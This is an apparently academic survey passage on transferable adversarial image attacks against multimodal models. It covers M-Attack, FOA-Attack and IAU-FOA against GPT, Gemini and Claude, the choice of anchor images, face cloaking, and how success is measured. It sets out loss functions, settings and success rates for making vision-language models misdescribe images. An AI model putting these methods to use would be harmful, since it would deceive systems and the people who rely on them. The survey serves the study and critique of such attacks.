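Cropping the attacked image was essential. Without any cropping, the attacked image came closest to the target in the surrogates' embedding space, but the attack had its lowest success rate on the victims. The attacks on the Segment Anything Model had also shown that progress on the surrogate need not improve transfer. Rotating or shifting the attacked image also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not, and cropping the target image made little difference. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

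### Matching parts of images by optimal transport

A vision transformer outputs one embedding for the whole image and one for each patch. M-Attack matches only the whole-image embedding. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FOA-Attack, which also uses the patch embeddings. It sorts each image's patch embeddings into a few groups with k-means clustering and represents each group by its average. Each average is a prototype of one part of that image, such as the background.

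The attack then has to decide which part of the attacked image should move towards which part of the target. Optimal transport treats this as a problem of moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. Suppose the attacked image shows a dog on a lawn and the target an aircraft in the sky, with two clusters each. The cost of a match is the cosine distance between the two clusters:

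| | Sky | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the lawn and dog clusters each took their lowest-cost match, both would move towards the sky and neither towards the aircraft. Optimal transport instead gives each of the four clusters half a unit of mass to send or receive. Matching lawn with sky and dog with aircraft has a transport cost of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55$. Matching lawn with aircraft and dog with sky has a lower cost of $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.30$, so the attack would move the lawn towards the aircraft and the dog towards the sky. The matching does not depend on where the parts are in the image.

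FOA-Attack uses a faster approximate method, the Sinkhorn algorithm, which spreads the goods a little. At the paper's smoothing setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, about 92% of the goods in this example would follow the cheaper plan. For each encoder, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(z', z_t) + \eta \sum_{a,b} \pi_{ab}\, C_{ab}, \qquad \eta = 0.2,$$

where $z'$ and $z_t$ are the whole-image embeddings of the attacked and target images, $C_{ab}$ is the cost of matching cluster $a$ with cluster $b$, and $\pi_{ab}$ is the amount that the plan sends between them. The attack adds up the losses from several encoders and gives more weight to those whose loss is falling slowly.

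Jia and colleagues used the same settings as M-Attack: three encoders, 300 steps and a budget of 16/255. They tested 1,000 images with the prompt "Describe this image" and raised the threshold for success from 0.3 to 0.5. Their results date from May 2025.

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0% | 11.9% |
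| Claude 3.7 | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3% | 35.3% |

On 100 images, FOA-Attack also succeeded 81% of the time on the reasoning model o3, compared with 67% for M-Attack.

FOA-Attack consistently outperforms M-Attack, but some of the gain comes from a second attempt rather than from optimal transport. FOA-Attack starts with three clusters per image and tries again with five if the first attempt fails. In a test on 100 images, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 73 times. FOA-Attack succeeded 76 times with three clusters alone and 81 times with the second attempt included. Third and fourth attempts raised this to 84. M-Attack had no second attempt, so a fairer comparison would give it one. Removing the patch term lowered FOA-Attack's success on GPT-4o from 81 to 76 images, and removing the whole-image term lowered it to 78.

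Results for the older attacks also differ widely between papers. On GPT-4o, AttackVLM with the largest of the three encoders succeeded 2% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests and 39.7% in Jia and colleagues' tests. Jia and colleagues used a higher threshold, which should have lowered their figure, so the set-ups must also differ in some other way.

### A successor that leaves some parts unmatched

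Ordinary optimal transport makes every cluster send its full share of weight to the target, even when nothing there resembles it. An odd patch of background then pulls the image towards an accidental match. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) relaxes this rule. Its attack, IAU-FOA, penalises a cluster for sending more or less than its share, but weakens the penalty when the cluster's best match in the target is poor.

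IAU-FOA also evaluates five copies of the attacked image at every step, with brightness multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and with random changes to the strength of red, green and blue. It uses ten clusters and gives the patch term ten times its former weight. The surrogates are the three CLIP encoders, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone.

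In tests on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs each, the full attack averaged 85.5%. The average fell to 69.2% without the patch term and to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes. Replacing the relaxed matching with ordinary optimal transport lowered the full attack's average by only 4.3 points, so most of the patch term's benefit comes from matching patches at all.

The weighting of the encoders is harder to interpret. FOA-Attack favours encoders on which progress is slow, while IAU-FOA favours those on which similarity is rising fastest, and both papers report an improvement over equal weights. In the IAU-FOA paper, random weights also did slightly better than equal ones (81.7% compared with 80.0%), and the paper's own rule reached 85.5%.

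### What the transfer argument assumes

The IAU-FOA paper includes a theorem about why matching patches by optimal transport could help on an unseen victim. It compares optimal transport with a plan that matches every cluster equally with every other. It assumes that each of the $K$ clusters in the attacked image has one true counterpart in the target, and makes two further assumptions:

- On the surrogate, each cluster's true counterpart is cheaper to match than any other cluster, by at least $\Delta$.
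- A pixel change that makes a true pair more similar on the surrogate also brings the victim closer to the target. A change that makes a wrong pair more similar doesn't help the victim and may move it away. The size of the first effect is $A$ and that of the second is $B$, and individual pairs may deviate from these values by at most $\xi$.

If the victim's response is also smooth and the step is small enough, one gradient step with optimal transport brings the victim closer to the target than one with equal matching, provided that

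$$\frac{\lambda \log K}{\Delta} + \frac{2\xi}{A+B} < 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

The first term limits how much of the goods can go to wrong pairs. With the attack's settings, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $K = 10$, the inequality requires $\Delta$ to exceed 0.26 even if $\xi$ is zero, so true pairs would need a cosine similarity more than 0.26 higher than that of wrong pairs.

The proof relies mostly on the second assumption, that the surrogate and the victim respond alike to the same pixel changes, which is what an explanation of transfer has to establish. Jia and colleagues construct a small mathematical example that satisfies the assumptions, and state that it is no evidence about real models. They also acknowledge that the proof doesn't show whether the assumptions hold for any particular closed model. The theorem covers ordinary optimal transport and plain gradient steps, while the attack uses the relaxed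 version and keeps only the signs of the gradient. The theorem also doesn't address whether patch matching beats matching the whole-image embedding alone, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### Newer commercial models

Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on 1,000 image pairs per victim, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and the threshold of 0.5. They asked for descriptions of at most 25 words. They also reran M-Attack and FOA-Attack with the new set of five surrogates.

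| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 34.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 34.0% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 82.2% |

These rates are too high to be chance matches, since the weakest attack in the same test averaged 0.1%. M-Attack did much worse on these GPT models than it had on GPT-4o, but much better on the newer Claude models than on Claude 3.5 and 3.7. The two tests used different surrogates and prompts, so it is unclear how much of either change is due to the victim models.

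The researchers had tuned IAU-FOA's settings on these six victim models. In August 2026, they tested it on five models they had not used for tuning. It succeeded 55.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers also ran two rival attacks, including the second version of M-Attack. The better of the two succeeded 68.3% of the time on Claude Opus 5 but only 25.0% to 32.3% on the three GPT-5.6 models.

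Other work from 2026 also finds that recent models remain vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks transferred poorly because they relied on a single embedding from the surrogate's final layer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples sent through the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These examples were selected, so they show that such attacks can survive the browser versions' image processing, but not how often they do.

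Success rates fall sharply if the description has to match the target closely. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results at a threshold of 0.9. On GPT-5.4, M-Attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, FOA-Attack 0.6% and the paper's own method 3.8%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.1%, 3.5% and 12.1%.

The threshold probably explains most of the difference from the rates in the table, because the average similarity scores in the two papers are close (0.268 and 0.255 for M-Attack on GPT-5.4). Jia and colleagues instructed their judge to give a score between 0.5 and 0.7 when two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or omit details. A victim model can therefore count as fooled if it reports a dog in an image of a panda, even if it misses everything else in the target picture.

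## How anchors are chosen and how the choice is tested

An attacker usually has many candidates for the anchor, such as hundreds of aircraft photographs or a large set of generated pictures. Researchers have proposed different rules for picking or combining them, for example by choosing the most typical example or the one furthest from the clean image. The reported gains range from about one percentage point to more than thirty, but several experiments also changed other parts of the attack.

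### The most representative point under each distance

If the attack uses squared Euclidean distance, minimizing the distance to the mean of a set of examples also minimizes the total distance to the examples themselves.

Cosine similarity compares only directions, so the best point is slightly different. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the examples' features, each scaled to length 1, and let $v$ be a possible anchor, also of length 1. The summed similarity is

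$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v \cdot z_i = v \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i ,$$

which is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as the sum. The best anchor is therefore the mean of the scaled features, scaled to length 1 again. Scaling the examples first matters if their lengths differ. For the features (10, 0) and (0, 1), the plain mean points almost exactly along the first, and its two similarities add up to 1.09. After scaling, the mean points halfway between them, and the total is 1.41.

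Some image-retrieval systems use hashing, which turns each image into a short code of zeros and ones. The system returns the stored images whose codes are closest to the query's in Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes differ. Each position adds to the distance separately, so the code with the smallest total distance to a set of codes takes the majority value at every position. For the codes 1100, 1010 and 0110, this gives 1110, which differs from each of them in one position, for a total distance of 3. Each of the original codes differs from each of the other two in two positions, for a total of 4.

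Bai and colleagues used a majority vote to choose the anchor in a 2020 attack on retrieval systems. The attacker collects the codes of many images from the target class, takes their majority vote as the anchor code, and perturbs a query image until its code is close to the anchor. The system then returns images from the target class.

However, the point that best summarizes a class may not be the best anchor. The perturbation budget may be too small for the attack to get close to it, and the class may be arranged differently in the victim model's feature space than in the surrogate's.

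### Easy examples from crowded regions

In 2023, Gao, Qi and colleagues, in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, proposed aiming at the regions where the target class has the most examples, on the grounds that different networks agree more there. They support this with a theorem about two networks and a ball of fixed radius around one training image. Let $\rho$ be the density of the class in the ball, meaning the number of its training images there divided by the ball's volume. Suppose that the two networks' average outputs for those images differ by at most $\gamma$. With high probability, their average outputs for new images of the class in the ball then differ by at most

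$$B(\rho) + \gamma ,$$

where $B(\rho)$ shrinks as the density rises.

The theorem only weakly supports the attack. $B$ grows very quickly with the number of pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is far above 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. The theorem also concerns real images of the target class that are close together in pixel space. It does not cover a slightly perturbed photograph of a dog, which is still far from every aircraft photograph in pixel space.

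Density is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so Gao and colleagues look for easy examples instead. According to a second theorem, which relies on several assumptions about the loss, training reduces the loss faster in dense regions. If training stops early, images with a low loss are therefore more likely to lie in such a region. A small gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is another sign, because it suggests that nearby images also have a low loss. In an overfitted network, the loss may be low nearly everywhere, which would make this test useless.

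To build the anchor for a class, the attacker finds the tenth-smallest loss and the tenth-smallest gradient among that class's training images. The attacker then averages the logits of the images that fall below both values, which number at most nine.

Gao and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16, using three attack procedures and six pairs of surrogate and victim. They compared the screened anchor with a random example of the target class, keeping the procedure and the squared-distance loss the same. The screened anchor did better in all 18 cases, by 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points. For example, with the momentum attack from ResNet-34 to DenseNet-121, the screened anchor reached 20.1% and the random anchor 19.0%. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 19.8% in that case, and the screened anchor never exceeded it by as much as one point.

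The gain over the random anchor comes from the anchor, but it may not be due to density. The screened anchor can be an average of several images, while the random anchor is a single image, and averaging alone removes some incidental detail. The comparison does not include an average of an equal number of random images, which would separate the effect of density from that of averaging.

The full method, the Easy Sample Matching Attack (ESMA), trains one generator to push images towards the easy examples of any target class. Gao and colleagues report that it outperforms TTP and, with ten target classes, needs about a twentieth of the storage. The two methods also differ in their generators and training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the anchor.

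### A mixture of generated pictures

SGHA-Attack starts from a target sentence and uses a text-to-image model to draw a pool of pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that a single picture shows only one possible appearance of the target, which makes the attack sensitive to that picture. They keep the $K$ pictures whose embeddings are most similar to the sentence's and maximise a weighted sum of similarities:

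$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \cos\big(f(x'), f(x_k)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity between picture $k$ and the sentence. The default settings are $K = 5$ and $\tau = 5$. With such a high $\tau$, the formula gives nearly equal weights. A picture with a similarity of 0.35 gets only 2% more weight than one with 0.25, so the anchor is close to a plain average of the five selected pictures.

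On UniDiffuser, the similarity between the model's replies and the target sentence was 0.742 with one anchor. It peaked at five anchors and fell slightly with more. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra pictures being less relevant. The full attack, which uses five anchors by default, scored 0.771, so going from one anchor to five added at most about 0.03.

Their main ablation adds the five-picture term to an attack that matches only the target sentence. They also ran an attack that matches one generated picture as a baseline. All three attacks used a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the target.

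| What the attack matches | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target sentence | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| One picture | 72.1% | 82.8% | 61.0% |
| Target sentence and five pictures | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |

The ablation compares the first and third rows, so it introduces pictures and multiple anchors at the same time. The middle row suggests that most of the gain comes from using a picture, since a single picture accounts for 33 of the 39 points on LLaVA. The rest could come from the additional pictures, from selecting the best ones, or from keeping the sentence in the objective.

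The full attack also matches intermediate layers, and this made a larger difference on LLaVA. Using the layer term with the sentence, but without the five-picture term, raised the success rate to 92.9%. The targets at those layers are averages over the five pictures, so this result does not separate the effect of the anchors from that of the layers either.

### Photographs close to the target

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a second version of M-Attack. In the original M-Attack, cropping the attacked image changes which part of the perturbation is updated, but cropping the target image moves the anchor. A target crop may contain only background, and that step then moves the attack towards the wrong content.

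The new version changes the target image only slightly, with mirror flips, small rotations and crops that keep at least 90% of the image. For variety, it adds two auxiliary anchors, the MS-COCO photographs whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the target's. The target has a weight of 1 in the loss, and each auxiliary anchor has a weight of 0.15.

Zhao and colleagues justify this with two upper limits on how far an anchor can drift from the target's embedding. They assume the embedding changes by at most $L$ times the change in the pixels. If a heavy crop changes the pixels by $\alpha$ on average, the drift is at most $L\alpha$. If the anchor is instead a neighbouring photograph at a distance of $\delta$, with a mild pixel change of $\tilde{\alpha}$, the drift is at most $L\tilde{\alpha} + \delta$. The second limit is lower only if the neighbours are close enough to the target. Even then, the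 actual drift may not be smaller, because these are only upper limits.

On 100 image pairs, with a budget of 16/255 and a similarity threshold of 0.3, the second version raised the success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also averages the gradients from ten crops at every step, updates the image differently and uses another set of encoders, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of the anchors.

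A more direct test, an ablation on two models, gives only weak evidence that the auxiliary anchors help. With the averaging over crops already removed, removing the auxiliary anchors too lowered the attack's success rate from 44% to 32% on GPT-6 Luna and from 57% to 49% on GPT-6 Astra. But this step may also have brought back the heavy cropping of the target, which could explain some of the drop. The success rate of the complete attack at its default settings also varied by more than this between the paper's experiments, from 58% to 76% on GPT-6 Luna and from 60% to 69% on GPT-6 Astra.

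Zhao and colleagues also measured success rates of 1% to 3% for SGHA-Attack on the same three models as in the main comparison. They did not have the attack's generated images and used the target image as the only anchor, so the result can't be used to judge the mixture.

### Many captions for an unknown query

*Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for using several anchors. The paper concerns search systems that match images with text. A dishonest seller might want a product photograph to rank first whenever someone searches for a handbag, without knowing whether the buyer will type "red leather handbag" or "lightweight canvas tote". A photograph that matches one phrase may rank low for the other.

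The Proxy Targeted Attack collects sentences that contain the keyword and maximises the photograph's average cosine similarity to them. A second term can pull the photograph towards ordinary images to avoid detection, but it has zero weight when the system has no detector.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues compared this average with increasingly careful choices of a single caption. They used MS-COCO captions and ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text and sound in one space. They counted an attack as successful if the attacked image ranked first for a query the attacker had not seen.

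| Anchor | Cosine similarity to the mean caption | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One random caption | 0.66 | 14.1% |
| Caption closest to the mean, out of 50 | 0.76 | 13.0% |
| Caption closest to the mean, out of 500 | 0.78 | 17.7% |
| Caption closest to the mean, out of 5,000 | 0.79 | 18.1% |
| Many captions together | – | 49.0% |

This comparison isolates the anchor's effect well because the encoder, dataset and kind of loss stay the same. Searching through a hundred times as many captions gained only about five points, since even the best caption was still some distance from the mean direction. But the attacker had ImageBind's weights, so the test measures how well an anchor covers unseen queries, not whether the attack transfers to another model.

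The paper also proves a lower limit on the similarity between the attacked image and an unseen query. Let $v$ be the image's embedding, $t$ the query's and $z_j$ those of the captions, all of length 1. Then

$$v \cdot t \;\ge\; \min_j \, v \cdot z_j \;-\; h ,$$

where $h$ is the distance from $t$ to the nearest weighted average of the captions. A varied set of captions is more likely to have a weighted average close to the query, which makes $h$ small. The limit depends on the caption that the image matches worst, though, while the attack raises the average.

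Another experiment kept the number of captions at 50 and varied how much of each caption remained. Success rose from about 1% with only the keyword to about 55% with the full captions. When only the keyword remains, all 50 captions are the same word, so the attacker in effect has one anchor. In image classification, where the texts are short class descriptions that resemble one another, the same change raised success only from about 42% to 48%. Several anchors are therefore most useful when the possible targets differ widely.

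The source of the captions also matters. When they came from a different dataset, Flickr30k, the attack's success rate fell from 55.8% to 43.6% with many captions and from 14.1% to 4.4% with one.

Zhang and colleagues also designed a procedure, ProxySelect, for cleaning a pool of candidate texts:

1. Go through the pool and drop any text whose cosine similarity to an earlier one is 0.95 or more.
2. Drop texts that are unusually far from the embedding of the target concept.
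3. Group the rest into as many clusters as there are anchors to choose, and keep the text closest to each cluster's centre.

The tests compared ProxySelect with random selection from deliberately spoiled pools. ProxySelect raised success from 42.0% to 46.2% in the pool with added duplicates, from 31.6% to 37.9% in the pool with added outliers, and from 2.4% to 41.3% in the pool meant to test the clustering step. These tests isolate the effect of the selection rule, but they do not show how much it would help with a clean pool.

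In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues measured transfer in ImageNet classification. They used each of four encoders in turn as the surrogate and attacked the other three with a budget of 8/255. Matching several texts beat matching one in all twelve pairs, by 0.5 to 13.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from ImageBind to a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, where the success rate rose from 28.7% to 41.9%.

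### When to aim far away

The Activation Attack always targets the furthest example in its library, so its published comparisons with label-based attacks do not show whether this choice helps. Other attacks use close anchors, and which is better depends on the attacker's goal.

Suppose the budget lets the attacker move an image's features by 5 units, and the model stops classifying the image as a dog once they have moved 3. If any misclassification counts as success, an anchor 20 units away works because the features move the full 5 units toward it. An anchor 2 units away fails because the attack stops when the features reach it, and the model still classifies the image as a dog.

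Suppose an attack can move an image's features 5 units and must make the model report an aircraft, which the model does only when the features are within 2 units of those of an aircraft photograph. If the attack aims at a photograph 6 units away, it gets within 1 unit and succeeds. If it aims at one 20 units away, a gap of 15 units remains, and the model could report anything. The Activation Attack succeeded much more often on target classes that were already close to the clean image, which is consistent with this reasoning, although that test varied the target class and not the example within it.

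*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to degrade a vision-language model's answers in any way, so it has no target class. The attacker has the weights of the victim's image encoder but not those of the language model. The attacker first runs 3,000 photographs through the encoder, compresses the features, sorts them into 20 clusters and averages each cluster to get a prototype. The attack then pushes an image's features away from their clean values and towards the prototype least similar to those values. Mei and colleagues argue that only pushing the features away tends to change a few parts of the image's representation and leave others intact, so the model can still answer some questions correctly.

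The table compares attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B that use different anchors, all with a perturbation budget of 4/255. It shows how much of the model's original score each attack removed on two captioning datasets and one visual question-answering dataset.

| Anchor | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest image | 64.6% | 86.2% | 33.4% | 61.4% |
| Furthest image | 96.3% | 95.2% | 50.2% | 80.6% |
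| Mean of the images | 95.1% | 94.1% | 56.2% | 81.8% |
| Nearest prototype | 95.2% | 96.1% | 53.4% | 81.6% |
| Furthest prototype | 96.5% | 95.7% | 56.4% | 82.9% |

When the anchor is a single image, choosing a near or far one makes a large difference, because the nearest image is so similar to the clean one that moving towards it conflicts with moving away from the clean features. For prototypes, the difference is only 1.3 points, probably because even the nearest prototype is an average of many photographs and so is quite unlike any particular image. The furthest prototype improves on the plain mean by a similarly small amount, so the clustering adds little.

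A separate ablation, with 100 steps and without the method's other components, measured the benefit of having an anchor at all. Adding the furthest prototype as an anchor to an attack that only pushed away from the clean features lowered the score by a further 1.7 to 3.8 points on four datasets.

### Choosing another face

Face-cloaking tools perturb a person's photographs so that face recognition systems cannot identify them. The anchor is another face for the perturbed photographs to imitate. Fawkes (Shan et al., 2020) moves the embeddings of a user's photographs towards those of a very different person. *Ulixes* (Cilloni, Wang et al., 2022) tested this anchor choice against several others.

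Ulixes reverses the loss that trained the recognition network FaceNet. For a photograph $x$, its cloaked version $x'$ and another face $n$, it minimises

$$\max\big(\|f(x') - f(n)\|_2 - \|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 + m,\; 0\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the cloaked photograph is closer to the other face than to the original by at least the margin $m$. Cilloni and colleagues cloaked ten photographs of each of 25 people with full access to FaceNet, and tried margins from 0.2 to 2.0. The table shows how often the system still matched two photographs of the same person, so a lower rate is better for the user. The last column gives the average structural change to the image, where 0 means no change and people start to notice the change at about 0.2.

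| Face to imitate | Same-person pairs still matched | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| No cloaking | 91% | – |
| Furthest face | about 40% | 0.010 |
| Five random faces in turn | 21% to 37% | 0.016 |
| Furthest face, then five random faces | 37% to 52% | 0.016 |
| Nearest face at least $m$ away | 8% to 87% | 0.007 |
| None | 8.4% | 0.010 |

The furthest face worked poorly as an anchor because photographs of the same person tended to move to the same region of feature space, where they still matched one another, while random faces scatter them. The random method also uses five faces instead of one and alters the image more, so this comparison does not isolate the choice of anchor. In a closer test, adding the furthest face to the five random ones made the cloaking less effective without making it more visible.

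The good results for the nearest-face rule are misleading. At a margin of 0.2, where the rule does pick a similar face, the system still matched 87% of pairs. The rule performed better as the margin grew, but a larger margin also forces the attack to move the photograph further. Above about 1.8, there was usually no face far enough away, so the method used the original photograph instead, which is the same as using no target. Without a target, the cloaked photograph moves away from the original in a roughly random direction, which keeps a person's photographs from gathering in one place.

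Fawkes has a different purpose. Its users post cloaked photographs, hoping that a recognition system will train on them and learn the wrong features for the person shown. Moving the features of all the photographs toward the same distant identity may help, because the system then learns a consistent mistake. According to Cilloni and colleagues, whose tool competes with Fawkes, this protection loses almost half its effectiveness if even a third of the training photographs are uncloaked.

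## Measuring success and comparing with label-based attacks

Whether an anchor-based attack outperforms a label-based one depends partly on how researchers measure success. In one ImageNet experiment, feature matching either does as well as a label-based attack or succeeds almost four times as often, depending on which images are included in the denominator of the success rate. The choice of target labels, the number of attack steps and the use of random changes to the image can also reverse the ranking.

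### Which images to count

When Inkawhich and colleagues tested the Activation Attack, they reported the targeted success rate alongside a second measure, the targeted transfer rate. The second measure leaves out every image that failed on the surrogate:

$$\text{targeted transfer rate} = \frac{\text{images that surrogate and victim both give the target label}}{\text{images that the surrogate gives the target label}} .$$

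When attacks transfer from DenseNet-121 (the surrogate) to ResNet-50 (the victim) on ImageNet, the Activation Attack beats the label-based momentum attack by 0.3 percentage points if all images are counted (2.57% against 2.25%) and by 6.4 points if only images that succeed on the surrogate are counted (8.63% against 2.25%). The label-based attack's two rates are the same because it almost never fails on the surrogate. The Activation Attack produces the target label on the surrogate for only 20.1% of images, so its second rate excludes the other four fifths, including some that succeed on the victim. These excluded successes make up about a third of the 2.57%, since only 1.73% of all images succeed on both models (20.1% × 8.63%).

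Inkawhich and colleagues recommend the transfer rate for an attacker who wants the best chance of success in a limited number of attempts. They can test each image on the surrogate and send only those that work there. This makes sense if the attacker can use any of many photographs. An attacker who has to alter one particular photograph cannot discard it, so the rate over all images is the relevant measure.

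The transfer rate is also calculated on different images for each attack. It covers almost every image for the label-based attack, but only the fifth on which feature matching worked for the Activation Attack. Those images were probably easier to move. A fairer comparison would let the label-based attacker select images too, for example by keeping the fifth with the highest target logit on the surrogate.

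The same reversal occurs in the 2021 study of statistic alignment by Gao and colleagues. The Activation Attack had a lower success rate than the label-based momentum attack in all twelve pairs of surrogate and victim when measured over all images, but a higher targeted transfer rate in eight of them. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, for instance, the Activation Attack scored 1.96% to the momentum attack's 3.96% on the first measure, and 4.93% to 3.99% on the second.

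In their 2026 work on shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues instead divide an attack's transfer success rate by its success rate when the attacker has the victim model's weights. If an attack fools a victim 20% of the time by transfer and 40% of the time with access to its weights, the normalised rate is 50%. This ratio helps distinguish poor transfer from a victim that is hard to fool by any method. It can also make an attack that rarely succeeds look strong, so it needs to be reported with the raw transfer rate.

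### Easy and hard target labels

Gao and colleagues also varied the target label. They ranked the classes by the model's confidence on the clean image, then used the quadratic Pair-wise loss to craft adversarial images on DenseNet-121 and attack ResNet-50. Targeted success was 38.0% when the target was the second-ranked class, 21.1% for the tenth, 11.2% for the hundredth, 5.1% for the five-hundredth and 1.7% for the last. Random targets had a success rate of 6.1% in a separate test that used a slightly different layer.

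Using the second-ranked class as the target makes a targeted attack nearly the same as an untargeted one, because an image pushed out of its own class often lands in the second-ranked class. This choice of target can also favour the wrong method when attacks are compared. The comparison below of three label-based losses is from *On Success and Simplicity*, by Zhao and colleagues. Po+Trip is an earlier loss that measures the distance to the target label in a curved space and also pushes the image away from its original class.

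| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| Last | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy is the best of the three for the second-ranked class and the worst for every other rank in the table, so a researcher who tested only the easiest targets would have picked it.

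Some classes are also harder to reach than others, whatever the starting image. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". The paper attributes this to models recognising some classes by features such as colour, which a small perturbation cannot easily reproduce. Many generators are tested on only a few target classes, so their results depend heavily on the choice of classes.

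### The challenge from a simple logit loss

Zhao and colleagues argued that the field had been comparing its more resource-intensive attacks with label-based attacks that were stopped too early. They took 1,000 images from the 2017 competition, each with an assigned target label, and attacked four networks with a perturbation budget of 16 and a step size of 2. Every attack used momentum, random resizing and padding, and gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image. Only the loss and the number of steps varied. A run of 300 steps took about three seconds per image on one GPU.

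| Loss | ResNet-50 to VGG-16: 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50: 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% | 13.1% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| Po+Trip | 18.8% | 34.2% | 34.4% | 10.1% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% |

After 20 steps, the three losses have fairly similar success rates, but after 300, the logit loss succeeds more than twice as often as cross-entropy. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit attack from ResNet-50, averaged five runs, and got almost the same results. The attack succeeded 62.4% of the time on VGG-16 and 71.8% on DenseNet-121, compared with the 72.5% Zhao and colleagues had found on DenseNet-121.

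Stopping an attack early can also reverse the ranking of methods. In a test with several surrogates and a held-out victim of similar design, Po+Trip averaged 56.8% after 20 steps and cross-entropy averaged 51.6%. After 100 steps, cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4%. The logit loss reached 88.1%, so the test had become too easy to show much difference between the methods. When Zhao and colleagues removed the surrogates similar in design to the victim, the logit loss was far ahead again.

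One test compared the logit attack with TTP, a generator that learns to match the surrogate's outputs for real target images, using ten target classes and two perturbation budgets.

| Budget | Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Four ResNets to DenseNet-121 | Four ResNets to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
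| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

TTP outperforms the logit attack only with a single surrogate and the larger perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its perturbations rely on visible patterns of the target class, which do not fit within a small budget. The logit attack also needs no training images or class-specific generators, although a trained generator produces each adversarial image faster.

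### Unequal augmentation

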